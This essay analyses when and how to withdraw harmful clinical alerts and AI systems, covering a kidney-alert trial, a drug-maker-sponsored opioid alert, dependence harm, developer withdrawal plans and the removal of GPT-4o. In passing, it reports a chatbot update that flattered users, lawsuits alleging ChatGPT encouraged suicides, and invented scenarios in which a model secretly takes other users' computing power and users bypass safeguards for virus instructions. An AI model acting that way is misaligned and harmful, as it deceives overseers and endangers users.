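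Acute kidney injury is a sudden drop in how well the kidneys filter the blood. It affects about 15% of hospital patients, and doctors often miss it because it causes no symptoms. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested whether telling doctors about it would help. The trial ran at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island from March 2018 to December 2019 and included 6,030 patients. When software detected a rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, it randomly assigned the patient to a live or silent alert. A live alert popped up when anyone who could order treatment opened the patient's record. It linked to a list of suggested tests, and the researchers kept anything risky, such as intravenous fluids, off the list.

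The main outcome combined worsening kidney injury, dialysis and death within 14 days. It occurred in 21.3% of patients with a live alert and 20.9% of the others (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). In both groups 8.9% died. The results differed sharply between the four teaching hospitals, which train junior doctors, and the two that were not teaching hospitals. (The teaching hospitals' deaths come from subtracting the other hospitals' deaths from the totals.)

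| Hospitals | Patients | Relative risk, combined outcome | Deaths with alert | Deaths without | Relative risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 5,265 | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07) | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Non-teaching | 765 | 1.49 (1.12 to 1.98) | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

At the non-teaching hospitals, about 27 more patients died with the alert than would have died at the other group's rate. At the teaching hospitals, about 28 fewer died. The two differences nearly cancel out, so a health system that checked only its overall death rate would have seen nothing wrong.

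### Harm or chance?

There is a reasonable case that the harm was real. A difference in deaths this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.003). The death rate among patients without alerts was 8.6%, the same as for patients with kidney injury at the same hospitals two years before the trial, so it wasn't unusually low. Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start lowers the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58, but the interval (1.08 to 2.31) still excludes 1.

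The p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Wilson and colleagues had planned to test whether the alert's effect differed between hospitals, and that test was borderline for deaths (p = 0.05). But they grouped the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, and some of those splits will look striking by chance. The researchers call the finding "hypothesis generating", but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", which a subgroup of 765 patients can't establish.

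Other trials don't suggest that kidney alerts generally increase deaths. In an earlier trial by Wilson at a different hospital, 7.7% of patients died with an alert and 7.1% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. In *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients*, Wilson (2025) also presents a later trial of 5,060 patients, in which the alerts targeted specific drugs that can damage the kidneys. In that trial, 10.0% died with the alert and 11.2% without (relative risk 0.90, interval 0.77 to 1.06). In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, though kidney injury was less likely to get worse.

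If the original alert did raise deaths at the two hospitals, the true increase was probably smaller than 82%, since researchers tend to notice a subgroup when chance has exaggerated its result. But the alert had no overall benefit, so even weak evidence of harm is a good reason to switch it off.

### The search for a cause

In The BMJ's *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (2021), Wilson describes how the team reviewed every death at the non-teaching hospitals and found ordinary causes such as heart failure, cancer and sepsis. Wilson had expected to find that doctors had given patients too much fluid. Across the whole trial, doctors ordered intravenous drips slightly more often with the alert (38.4% compared with 34.8%), but neither fluids, drugs nor visits from kidney specialists explained the extra deaths at the non-teaching hospitals.

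Wilson and colleagues suggest that the alerts may have distracted doctors from more urgent problems, or led them to take unnecessary action for fear of a lawsuit. Larger teaching hospitals might also have safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that smaller hospitals lack. Wilson told Coons (2021), in *Researchers and IRBs Reconsider Minimal Risk After Trial Results*, that the harm could have happened differently in each patient, just as a benefit would. That is possible but hard to distinguish from chance, because neither would produce a consistent pattern across patients.

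The trial's safety check could not have caught the problem because it took place halfway through planned recruitment, before the two non-teaching hospitals had enrolled anyone. Wilson's team now starts its trials at teaching hospitals, checks safety before expanding to non-teaching ones, and checks again there.

Any harm would probably have ended when the alerts were withdrawn. The trial randomised patients, not doctors, so the same doctors would often have treated patients in both groups. Patients without alerts died at the same rate as before the trial, so doctors do not seem to have carried a dangerous habit over to them.

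### A pain alert paid for by a drug maker

Practice Fusion gave doctors free health record software and made some of its money from drug companies that sponsored alerts. One of these alerts encouraged doctors to treat pain, with opioids among the options. It followed fixed rules and did not predict anything, but its history is unusually well documented because the company admitted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020).

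The document does not name the drug maker, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies* identifies it as Purdue, which makes OxyContin. Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in 2013 and discussed using the software to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioids, including whether they had a history of substance abuse. Instead, they built an alert to increase sales of Purdue's extended-release opioids, which are highly addictive. Purdue paid nearly $1 million, and Practice Fusion forecast that the alert would bring in 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in opioid sales.

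The alert went live on July 6, 2016 and had three stages:

1. It asked the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
3. If the pain continued, or a patient with chronic pain had completed the questionnaire, it told the doctor to make a treatment plan and offered a menu of options.

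The menu listed opioids, including extended-release ones, alongside physical therapy, ordinary painkillers and surgery. It presented all the options equally, even for patients who had never taken an opioid. But national guidelines published that March advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and, if they did prescribe opioids, to start with short-acting ones. Purdue's director of electronic marketing had asked for extended-release opioids to be an option, and Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience of treating pain, approved the change.

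In December 2016, Practice Fusion showed Purdue data in which 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. Doctors may give these drugs to the patients with the most stubborn pain, so the comparison was not a fair test of them. At the same meeting, a Purdue lawyer considered pausing the programme. The programme continued until the spring of 2019, by which time the alert had fired about 230 million times.

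Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million to Resolve Criminal*. The settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts, but the claims about those are only allegations.

### Prescribing after the alert ended

The company admitted that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. This alone doesn't show that the alerts changed prescribing, because doctors whose patients are in more pain would see more alerts and prescribe more opioids anyway. Li and Zhou (2025) made a better comparison in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*. They followed 57,138 doctors from 2013 to 2021, using prescriptions paid for by Medicare. Of these, 5,401 had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the pain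 alert existed, so they could not have chosen it for the alert. The rest worked in the same areas and specialties but used other software. The table gives the average number of long-acting opioid prescriptions per doctor per year.

| Period | Practice Fusion doctors | Other doctors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alert (2013–2015) | 16.2 | 17.5 | −1.3 |
| Alert on (2016–2018) | 13.7 | 13.9 | −0.1 |
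| After removal (2019–2021) | 9.5 | 8.7 | +0.8 |

Prescribing fell in both groups as the dangers of opioids became better known, but it fell more slowly among the Practice Fusion doctors. Li and Zhou estimate that these doctors wrote 5.9% more prescriptions for long-acting opioids than expected while the alert was on and 11.6% more after it ended. These difference-in-differences estimates adjust for patients and local trends.

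A summary from Columbia Business School, where Li works, describes the second figure as 11.6% more opioids than other doctors prescribed. In the raw averages, the Practice Fusion doctors wrote about 9% more long-acting prescriptions than the others. The 11.6% is relative to what they would have been expected to write, given that they started out writing fewer than the others.

The yearly estimates rose while the alert was running and levelled off from 2019, so the larger second figure also doesn't mean that prescribing got worse once the alert was off. The average for 2016 to 2018 is lower because it includes the early years, and even six months before the alert began. Removing the alert seems to have stopped the effect from growing without reversing it.

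### Habits, patients or an unrelated trend?

Li and Zhou think the alert changed doctors' habits. But long-acting opioids are addictive, and patients who started taking them in 2017 may still have wanted them in 2020. Li and Zhou argue against this explanation because the number of patients on the drugs rose, while the amount per patient did not detectably change. This doesn't rule out addiction, since patients who started under the alert and never stopped would also raise the number.

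Doctors who moved to a new city after 2019 are a better test of habit, because they would have left most of their patients behind. Their estimated increase was 13.9%, similar to the main result, but it was only marginally significant and the data include some time before they moved. Doctors who moved to another state had a larger increase, but there were few of them. Habit therefore probably explains some of the persistence, but it is unclear how much.

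The two groups might also have drifted apart for reasons unrelated to the alert. Practice Fusion doctors did not prescribe more short-acting opioids, antibiotics or antipsychotics while the alert was on, so they were not prescribing more of everything. But only three years of data precede the alert. If the later drift between the groups was as large as the largest change between those early years, the result is no longer significant at the 5% level.

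Li and Zhou's analysis of private insurance claims is less convincing. It implies that doubling the number of Practice Fusion doctors in an area raised spending on Purdue's drugs by about 44% after the alert ended. But these doctors made up only about 9% of the main sample, and their own long-acting opioid costs were about 31% higher than expected. That would add roughly 3% to an area's spending, so most of the 44% must come from other differences between areas.

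They also estimate that changed habits produced about 54% of the effect while the alert was on. The estimate counts any growth in the effect after the first year as habit, but the alert ran for only half of 2016, so some of the growth in 2017 would have occurred simply because doctors saw the alert all year.

### Why removal may not be enough

If the Practice Fusion doctors' prescribing had fallen by as much as the other doctors' did, they would have written about 7.4 long-acting prescriptions a year after 2019. This is a rough estimate of M_never. They actually wrote 9.5, which is M_off. The difference of 2.1 counts as dependence harm in the formula, although these doctors weren't struggling without the alert. They had apparently learned the wrong lesson from it. (Li and Zhou's adjusted estimate is smaller, at 1.4 prescriptions.)

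Removing the alert may have helped even without a full reversal, which would have brought M_off down to 7.4. If prescribing would have been 11 a year had the alert stayed on, removing it prevented 1.5 prescriptions per doctor each year, even though 2.1 more than normal remained. Anyone who checked only whether prescribing had returned to normal would miss that benefit.

Helpful prompts, such as those requiring clinicians to justify antibiotic prescriptions in writing, have mostly had shorter-lived effects. One difference is that following an antibiotic prompt means refusing something patients often want, while the pain alert made it easier to say yes. Doctors must also make a new decision about antibiotics for each cold, but they can keep renewing an opioid prescription.

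Until the settlement in January 2020, nobody told the doctors that a drug maker had paid for the alert, so they also had no reason to reconsider. Even then, Google searches for Practice Fusion did not noticeably rise. In states where people searched for the company more, the lasting effect on prescribing was significantly smaller. Those states may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that telling doctors what was wrong with an alert could help undo its effects. State limits on opioid prescriptions made no clear difference.

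A sepsis alert could leave a similar problem if doctors learned from it to give antibiotics too readily. In SCREEN, *Clostridioides difficile* infections were more common when the alert was visible. If doctors kept prescribing in the same way after a hospital removed such an alert, some of the extra infections would keep occurring. Nobody appears to have studied this.

### The burden of the alerts themselves

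Alerts also take up time. The kidney trial generated 226,316 of them, including silent ones, or about 38 per patient. If doctors spent five seconds on each of Practice Fusion's 230 million alerts, they lost about 320,000 hours.

Removing an alert clearly relieves this burden, as the change at Iowa's hospital did, but it is less clear that patients benefit. At Johns Hopkins Bayview, fewer warnings did not make doctors noticeably more attentive to the rest. In the kidney trial, the number of other alerts that doctors received explained none of the extra deaths, according to Wilson's 2025 presentation. The best measurement of harm to other people is still how much Chicago's gunshot alerts delayed the response to urgent 911 calls. A hospital could look for the same effect by comparing how long nurses take to reach other patients before and after it removes an alert.

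## Should dependence affect the decision to pull an unsafe AI system?

Switching off a system that does more harm than good should help people in the end. But if they have come to depend on it, they may be worse off at first, and whoever runs the system has to decide how much that matters.

Suppose an AI system does 6 units of harm and 4 units of good each month. A unit could be a death, or any other loss that people agree to count in the same way. Switching the system off ends both, saving a net 2 units a month. But if it disappears overnight, its users suffer a total of 12 further units of harm before they recover, on top of losing the good it did. Two months of preparation, in which a hospital might retrain staff or restart old checks, would halve this dependence harm to 6 units.

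Waiting two months to prepare causes 4 units of net harm and prevents 6, so the operator should prepare first. If the system does 8 units of harm a month instead of 6, waiting causes 8 units of net harm and still prevents only 6, so the operator should pull it at once. The table gives the total harm from each choice.

| Monthly harm | Pull at once | Prepare for two months, then pull | Leave on for a year |
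|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 24 |
| 8 | 12 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 48 |

Dependence changes the best date for removing the system, but leaving it on is the worst choice in both rows. The harm from dependence occurs once, while the net harm from the system continues for as long as it runs. Even in the first row, leaving it on does more harm than pulling it at once after six months. So dependence usually matters more for deciding when and how to withdraw a system than for deciding whether to.

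A quick repair is one exception. If the developer could make the system safe in three months, leaving it on until then would cause 6 units of harm, less than either kind of withdrawal would. This justifies waiting only if the repair arrives on time.

Waiting also makes sense only if people use the time to prepare. If they don't, and more people adopt the system, the loss from dependence might rise from 12 to 18 over six months. The operator would then have allowed 12 units of net harm and would still face a larger loss when it withdrew the system.

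If a system might cause a catastrophe, dependence should hardly affect even the date of withdrawal. A 1% chance each month of a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm adds 10 units to the expected monthly harm. Leaving the system running for two months to prepare would then cause 24 units of expected harm and prevent 6.

### If people never recover

The 12 units of harm from withdrawal might be 3 a month for four months. If the 3 a month never stopped, withdrawing the system would do more harm in the long run than leaving it on, which causes 2 a month, and dependence would determine whether to withdraw it at all. Preparation could make withdrawal the better choice again by cutting the permanent harm to 1.5 a month.

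A slow recovery doesn't have the same effect. Leaving the system on causes 240 units of harm over ten years. If removing it causes 3 units of harm a month during recovery, recovery would have to take more than 80 months for removal to cause more harm than leaving it on.

A hospital seems unlikely to become permanently dependent on alerts, because it can hire nurses and teach them to screen for sepsis. It is uncertain whether alerts make clinicians worse at their jobs even for a few months. But even a temporary decline can easily do permanent harm to a patient, who may die while the nurses are relearning old habits. The totals in the table include such deaths but don't show who bears the loss.

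### The watchman and the lighthouse

The people harmed by a withdrawal are often not the ones who benefit from it. Dependence on the alert harms patients on the ward next week, while many of those the removal protects may not fall ill for years. Next week's patients didn't choose the alert or decide to drop the old checks. Whoever encouraged the hospital to rely on the alert seems to owe them something, and two American court cases help show what.

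Stewart was a passenger in a truck in Cleveland when a train hit it at a busy crossing. The Erie Railroad employed a watchman there, although no law required one. Stewart knew about the watchman and took the lack of a warning to mean it was safe to cross. The watchman was in his hut or just outside it, and warned nobody until it was too late.

A federal appeals court upheld Stewart's award of damages. Writing for the court, Hickenlooper (1930), in *Erie R. Co. v. Stewart*, reasoned that a railway that has taught travellers to rely on a watchman must take reasonable care that their reliance "is not converted into a trap". It may stop providing the watchman, but it must first take reasonable care to warn people. (The railway had not actually ended the service, so the case did not turn on this point.)

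Another judge, Tuttle, agreed with the result but thought the railway owed the same duty to travellers who had never heard of the watchman. His view fits hospitals better, because few patients know that a sepsis alert is monitoring them and so they don't rely on it as Stewart relied on the watchman. But their nurses may rely on it, and the patients suffer if it fails.

The second case, *Indian Towing v. United States*, began when the tug *Navajo* ran aground on Chandeleur Island, near the mouth of the Mississippi, in October 1951. Seawater caused $62,659.70 in damage to the fertiliser on its barge. The companies involved blamed a lighthouse that had gone dark and alleged that the Coast Guard had not checked it for more than three weeks.

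Frankfurter (1955), writing for five of the nine Supreme Court justices, held that the Coast Guard had no duty to run a lighthouse there. But once the Coast Guard had led ships to rely on the light, it had to take due care to keep the light working, to notice if it went out, and then to repair it or warn sailors. The other four dissented because they thought Congress had not allowed such lawsuits against the government. The court ruled that the companies could sue but did not decide whether the Coast Guard had been careless.

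The duty to notice a failure matters most for alerts that stop silently, because users may assume that no alert was needed. When thyroid reminders went missing in Boston, doctors couldn't tell the affected patients from those whose tests were up to date.

Neither service was dangerous when it worked. If a lighthouse were in the wrong place and its light was drawing ships onto rocks, the Coast Guard should turn it off and tell sailors, even if they relied on it. This agrees with the decision model, in which dependence mostly affects how to withdraw a system rather than whether to. But a warning helps only people who can act on it. A captain can slow down or use a chart, while a hospital with nobody left to run screening rounds needs more than a warning.

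### Taking away your own safety net

Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but they disagree about whether withdrawing help does harm or allows it. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* describes Jeff McMahan's best-known example, in which a person jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net. McMahan thinks that the jumper's enemy kills the jumper if he takes the net away, but that the firefighter only allows the jumper to die if he moves it to catch two other people.

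Under McMahan's rule, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, someone who removes protection merely allows harm if they provided it and it either still needs something from them or has not yet begun to work. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers must keep paying for it, so switching it off would only allow harm. A supplier that remotely disabled software a hospital had bought and ran itself would be closer to doing harm.

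McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) adds a further condition that the person who withdraws the aid must not be responsible for the other person's need for it. An alert's supplier usually meets this condition for the lost benefit, because it didn't cause the patients' sepsis, but often fails to meet it for dependence harm. If nurses stopped their rounds because the supplier told them the software would find every case, the supplier helped create the need for the alerts.

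Similarly, the philosopher Frances Kamm argues that letting someone die can be more acceptable than killing, partly because the victim loses only life he would have had through the other person's help. By that reasoning, patients have a stronger complaint about dependence harm than about an equal lost benefit, because the alert gave them that benefit in the first place.

But the complaint may be mainly about what the provider did earlier. McMahan later accepted that withdrawing aid can count as letting someone die even when the provider caused the need for it. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), a critical reply, discusses his example of someone who infects a person with a deadly disease, keeps him alive, and then stops the aid. In McMahan's view, stopping the aid lets the earlier act of infecting him become a killing. Similarly, a developer's main wrong may be encouraging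 people to depend on a system without planning for its removal, and leaving a dangerous system on can't undo that.

The reply rejects the idea that killing is harder to justify than letting die. In one of its examples, a machine gives a dying man a drug, and his body has adapted to it so completely that the shock of stopping it would kill him. His doctors then discover that the drug isn't prolonging his life, and that he will lose consciousness for good at the same moment whether they stop it or not. Stopping the drug would still kill him, but that seems no worse than letting him die of his disease.

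This example closely parallels dependence harm because the withdrawal itself causes the death. But the man loses no conscious life, whereas someone who dies because a ward's staff have forgotten how to screen patients might have lived for decades. The example shows that causing harm by withdrawal can be permissible when the victim loses nothing, but not that larger losses should count for less.

### Why dependence might deserve less weight

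The most serious objection is that counting dependence rewards developers for creating it. In the first example, for the first six months, leaving the system on does less harm than pulling it at once. If the developer could increase the harm due to dependence from 12 units to 36, that period would grow to eighteen months. It might do so by discouraging customers from keeping a backup, or by advertising how many staff they could do without.

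Ignoring dependence would remove that incentive, but patients would suffer for what the developer did. It would be better to consider patients' losses when choosing the withdrawal date and make the developer compensate them. Before the system goes on sale, a regulator could also set a maximum preparation period, so that failing to prepare wouldn't give the developer more time. But if hospitals aren't ready by the deadline, the regulator will want to extend it, and a developer that expects an extension has little reason to prepare. Large penalties for missing the deadline would help, though probably not enough if the developer is close to bankruptcy.

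People may also give too much weight to harm when they can identify the victim. If a patient dies of sepsis a week after a hospital removes its alert, the family can name the patient and say that the alert would have fired. The victims of a harmful alert are harder to find. Wilson's team could not identify any, even after reviewing every death at the two hospitals where kidney alerts may have killed people. A committee that listened only to people who could describe their own loss would keep too many harmful systems.

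This bias can also lead to a hasty removal after one well-publicised death, while the people who then die without the system appear only in the statistics. The committee should estimate the losses from keeping the system and from removing it in the same units, including losses among people it cannot identify.

Predictions that withdrawal will be disastrous may also be wrong. Controlled studies of withdrawn prompts mostly found that people lost some or all of their improvement but did not clearly do worse than before the prompts were introduced. Suppliers have an obvious reason to exaggerate what would happen without their product, and users who like it may sincerely exaggerate too.

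But overestimating dependence isn't always the more harmful mistake. Suppose an operator expects pulling the system at once to cause 12 units of harm, and so spends two months preparing.

| True cost of dependence if pulled at once | Total cost if pulled at once | Total cost with two months' preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| 24 | 24 | 4 + 12 = 16 |

If the true figure is 4, preparing wastes 2 units. If it is 24, an operator who dismissed the warnings and pulled the system at once would lose 8 units by not preparing. A short delay is therefore a reasonable precaution when the monthly harm is modest, but it is the greater risk when the harm is large or might be catastrophic.

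### Plans for withdrawing advanced AI models

AI developers face this problem on a larger scale, because thousands of products can rely on one model. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a developer could restrict or withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. It warns that shutting down a model could lead to deaths in some industries.

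They expected users' dependence to make withdrawal harder as more people adopted the models and used them for more sensitive work. Customers, shareholders and perhaps regulators would then press developers to keep the models available. Microsoft pulled its abusive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days, before other products had come to rely on either model.

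Much of the advice covers measures short of full withdrawal. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, disable features or forbid risky uses. It can also keep the model running only for a list of safety-critical customers.

This can be much better than treating all users alike. Suppose that in the first example, hospitals account for 9 of the 12 units of dependence harm, but only 1 of the 6 units of monthly harm and 1 of the 4 units of good. Cutting off everyone else at once causes 3 units of harm. The hospitals can then prepare for two months with no net harm and suffer 4.5 units when they lose access. The total is 7.5, compared with 10 if everyone has two months to prepare.

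The approach fails if the exceptions are dangerous. In one of the report's invented scenarios, people bypass a model's safeguards to get instructions for making a deadly virus. The company considers keeping access for trusted customers, but decides that attackers could break into their accounts, so it cuts off everyone.

O'Brien and colleagues also recommend that developers and customers agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator, and that contracts require one where an interruption could do serious harm. They acknowledge that a contract can settle who is liable without preventing the harm, because customers may neglect their backups. An older model may have the same fault as the one it replaces. In another scenario, a model secretly takes computing power from other users, and the company keeps its earlier models off until it has checked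 whether they could do the same.

They suggest that for some uses, limiting AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback. Their example is the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The same could apply to a hospital that plans to dismiss the only staff who can screen patients by hand. If nobody could replace the system in an emergency, people should object before the hospital comes to depend on it.

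The report left open which users would suffer most from losing a model, and how badly. Without those estimates, a developer can't replace the invented 12 units with a reliable number. The plan also works only while the developer controls access, because the developer can't take back a model once anyone can download it.

A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), treats these restrictions as one of several layers of defence. It stresses that developers need continuous monitoring and thresholds for acting. Setting the thresholds early would help once a product becomes indispensable, because the developer would have decided what counts as too dangerous before it had many customers to lose.

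### A seizure warning that a patient wanted to keep

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, had had severe epilepsy since she was three. Before she joined a trial of a brain implant made by the company NeuroVista, she couldn't go to the supermarket alone and barely left the house, according to the ethicist Frederic Gilbert. (He was speaking to MIT Technology Review, which the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* quotes.)

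Leggett's implant recorded electrical activity from the surface of her brain. Software that had learned her patterns estimated when a seizure was likely and sent an alert to a hand-held unit. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a profile of Leggett, describes her first alert. She was at the hairdresser when a red light came on. She had been told to expect about fifteen minutes' warning, which was enough time to get home and into bed.

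NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, and Leggett's neurologist told her the implant would have to be removed. She and her husband tried to buy it from the company and were prepared to remortgage their house, Gilbert told MIT Technology Review. She kept it for as long as she could, then had the surgery.

Harmful warnings were not the reason for removing the implant, but it would have become less safe without a company to support it. The battery could run out, a wire could break or the site could become infected. In the decision model, the monthly harm was low and likely to rise, which was a reason to delay removal but not to rule it out.

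If Leggett had only returned to a life at home, she would have lost a benefit, but she seems to have suffered more than that. Gilbert's case report describes lasting trauma after the implant was removed, which she couldn't have suffered if she had never had it. If the trauma never fully passed, hers is the kind of case in which dependence bears on whether to withdraw a device at all.

Leggett would also have borne most of the risk of keeping the implant. Her wish to keep it should therefore count for much more than a hospital's wish to keep a sepsis alert, because the alert's harms fall on patients who had no say. If an engineer and a surgeon could have kept the device reasonably safe, she should probably have had the choice.

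Other patients felt differently about the same device. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen people who had it. Four felt more confident or more in control, and one ignored the warnings. The sixth became depressed because the unit was "always beeping and always red", which kept reminding her of an illness she had preferred not to think about. Removal may have been a relief for her, so a single decision for all fifteen patients would have been wrong for somebody.

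One of the four, whose story closely resembles Leggett's, said of the device that "it became me". Gilbert and colleagues describe her as functionally dependent on its predictions. She felt able to bathe and bake safely, and said that nothing could stop her, which the researchers consider a possibly distorted view of her own abilities. If the warnings led her to take more risks, a seizure the device missed could have hurt her more than one before the implant, so strong attachment to an alert doesn't prove that it keeps someone safe.

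Tubig and Gilbert, in *The Trauma of Losing Your Own Identity Again*, expect trials of brain implants to become more frequent. The duty to people who come to rely on the implants is easiest to meet before the first operation, when a company can still set aside money for years of support or careful removal. By the time NeuroVista's patients had to negotiate with the company, it had nothing left to offer them.

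### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, in May 2024. Many users liked its warmth, and some came to treat it as a friend. In April 2025 an update made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. This was easy because users had not had time to depend on the new version and the old one was still available.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Some users complained of losing a tool they had built their work around, and others of losing a companion. Within about a day, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that paying customers could have GPT-4o back. He later said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on for work, and promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o. The company gave about two weeks' notice in late January 2026 and removed the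 model from ChatGPT again on February 13.

OpenAI presented the first removal as an upgrade, not as a response to danger, so it wasn't a decision to pull an unsafe system. But it shows what happens when a company skips the preparation. The protests led OpenAI to restore the model, so any harm it was doing continued for another six months. A company that gave notice at the start might have finished the removal sooner.

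OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o on a given day by the time of the second removal. This is weak evidence that nearly everyone had recovered from the first, because newer models were the default and free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, 0.1% could also be several hundred thousand people. Those who still chose it were probably the most attached, so the average user's easy switch is a poor guide to how the removal would affect them.

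Meanwhile, several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their relatives to kill themselves while it was running GPT-4o. If the families are right, the people most attached to the model may include some of those it was harming. Their wish to keep it would then be weak evidence that they were better off with it, since people also miss things that are bad for them. But suddenly losing a companion could be dangerous for the same people, so they would need extra help even if removing the model was justified.

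Leggett's attachment to her implant and a lonely user's attachment to a chatbot can sound very similar in an interview, but they differ in what the product did for the person. Online protests over the removal of GPT-4o can't show how large the loss was, because people who felt relieved or didn't care had little reason to post. OpenAI could have learned more by removing the model for randomly chosen groups of consenting users at different times, with support available, and comparing how they fared.

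## How can an alert be withdrawn safely and its removal measured?

An alert's accuracy can fall because the alert works, and a hospital may then consider withdrawing it. If nurses treat the patients the alert flags and those patients stay well, the records will contain many apparent false alarms.

### Why accuracy can mislead

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

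The opposite can happen when a hospital uses predictions to ration treatment. In another of their examples, a model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. He and others like him die without it. When developers retrain the model on these records, it predicts 0% survival for such patients.

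van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out mathematically when a model can do harm and still look accurate. In their main example, a hospital limits radiotherapy for terminal cancer to the patients whom a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

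The table uses invented numbers for a successful shock alert and for this radiotherapy rule. The last column is the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Event | Higher-risk group | Lower-risk group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, before the alert | 60 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 0.72 |
| Shock, with the alert | 20 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 0.57 |
| Death, before the radiotherapy rule | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.60 |
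| Death, with the rule | 375 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.68 |

The alert's AUC falls even though it prevents 40 cases of shock, while the radiotherapy rule's AUC rises even though it causes 75 deaths. A committee that judged both models by the change in AUC would mistakenly withdraw the alert and keep the radiotherapy rule.

The direction of the change in AUC can still show whether the model helped or harmed patients if we know how the hospital treated them before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if nobody used to get the treatment and the hospital now gives it to high-risk patients, a falling AUC means the model helped and a rising one means it did harm. If everyone used to get the treatment, the reverse is true. But their proofs assume that patients fall into only two groups, that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Sepsis wards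 don't meet these conditions, since doctors were already treating some patients before any alert arrived.

They also suggest that successful treatment might explain results like the Epic model's low accuracy at Michigan. Successful treatment can't explain much of that result, because the alerts were live on only some of the hospital's units.

Their second result is that a model well calibrated both before and after launch hasn't changed patients' risk of the event it predicts. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% risk, 30% go on to have the event. In the table, the higher-risk patients had a 30% risk of shock before the alert. If the model still gives them 30% after launch, and 30% still go into shock, the alert hasn't prevented any shock in that group. Either staff treat these patients as they did before, or the extra treatment doesn't work.

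An alert may have changed patients' outcomes even if its model stayed well calibrated. For example, a sepsis alert can lead to earlier antibiotics that save patients without preventing their sepsis. Deaths would then fall, but sepsis would remain as common as predicted, so the model would stay well calibrated. The model could also stay well calibrated by coincidence, if the alert prevented some cases of sepsis while the hospital began admitting sicker patients.

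Retraining can make matters worse by accidentally withdrawing the alert from patients it helps. After the successful shock alert, the records show a 10% risk in the higher-risk group. A model trained on those records will estimate these patients' risk at about 10%, and if the alert threshold is 20%, it will stop flagging them. Their risk could then return to 30%.

### Leaving some patients without a score

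One way to avoid this is a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom the hospital withholds the model's output. Their outcomes show the risk without the model, so developers can retrain the model on these patients' records alone. If the hospital chooses the group at random, comparing its outcomes with everyone else's also shows whether the model helps.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses whether hold-out sets are fair. The main argument for using them is that without one, each update could make the model less accurate for everybody. The main argument against is that doctors are supposed to use all the available information for the patient in front of them. Patients in the hold-out set give up a possible benefit for the sake of later patients, usually without knowing it.

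Asking for consent would address part of that objection, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may work badly for everyone else. Withholding the alert from whole hospitals or districts gives neighbours the same care, but it makes care depend on where people live.

Chislett and colleagues think a hold-out set is easier to defend for SPARRA, a Scottish score that tells family doctors which patients are likely to need emergency admission within a year. The danger is rarely immediate, and the score is only a small part of the doctor's decision. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model because patients whose sepsis is missed can die quickly, and people that ill can't give proper consent.

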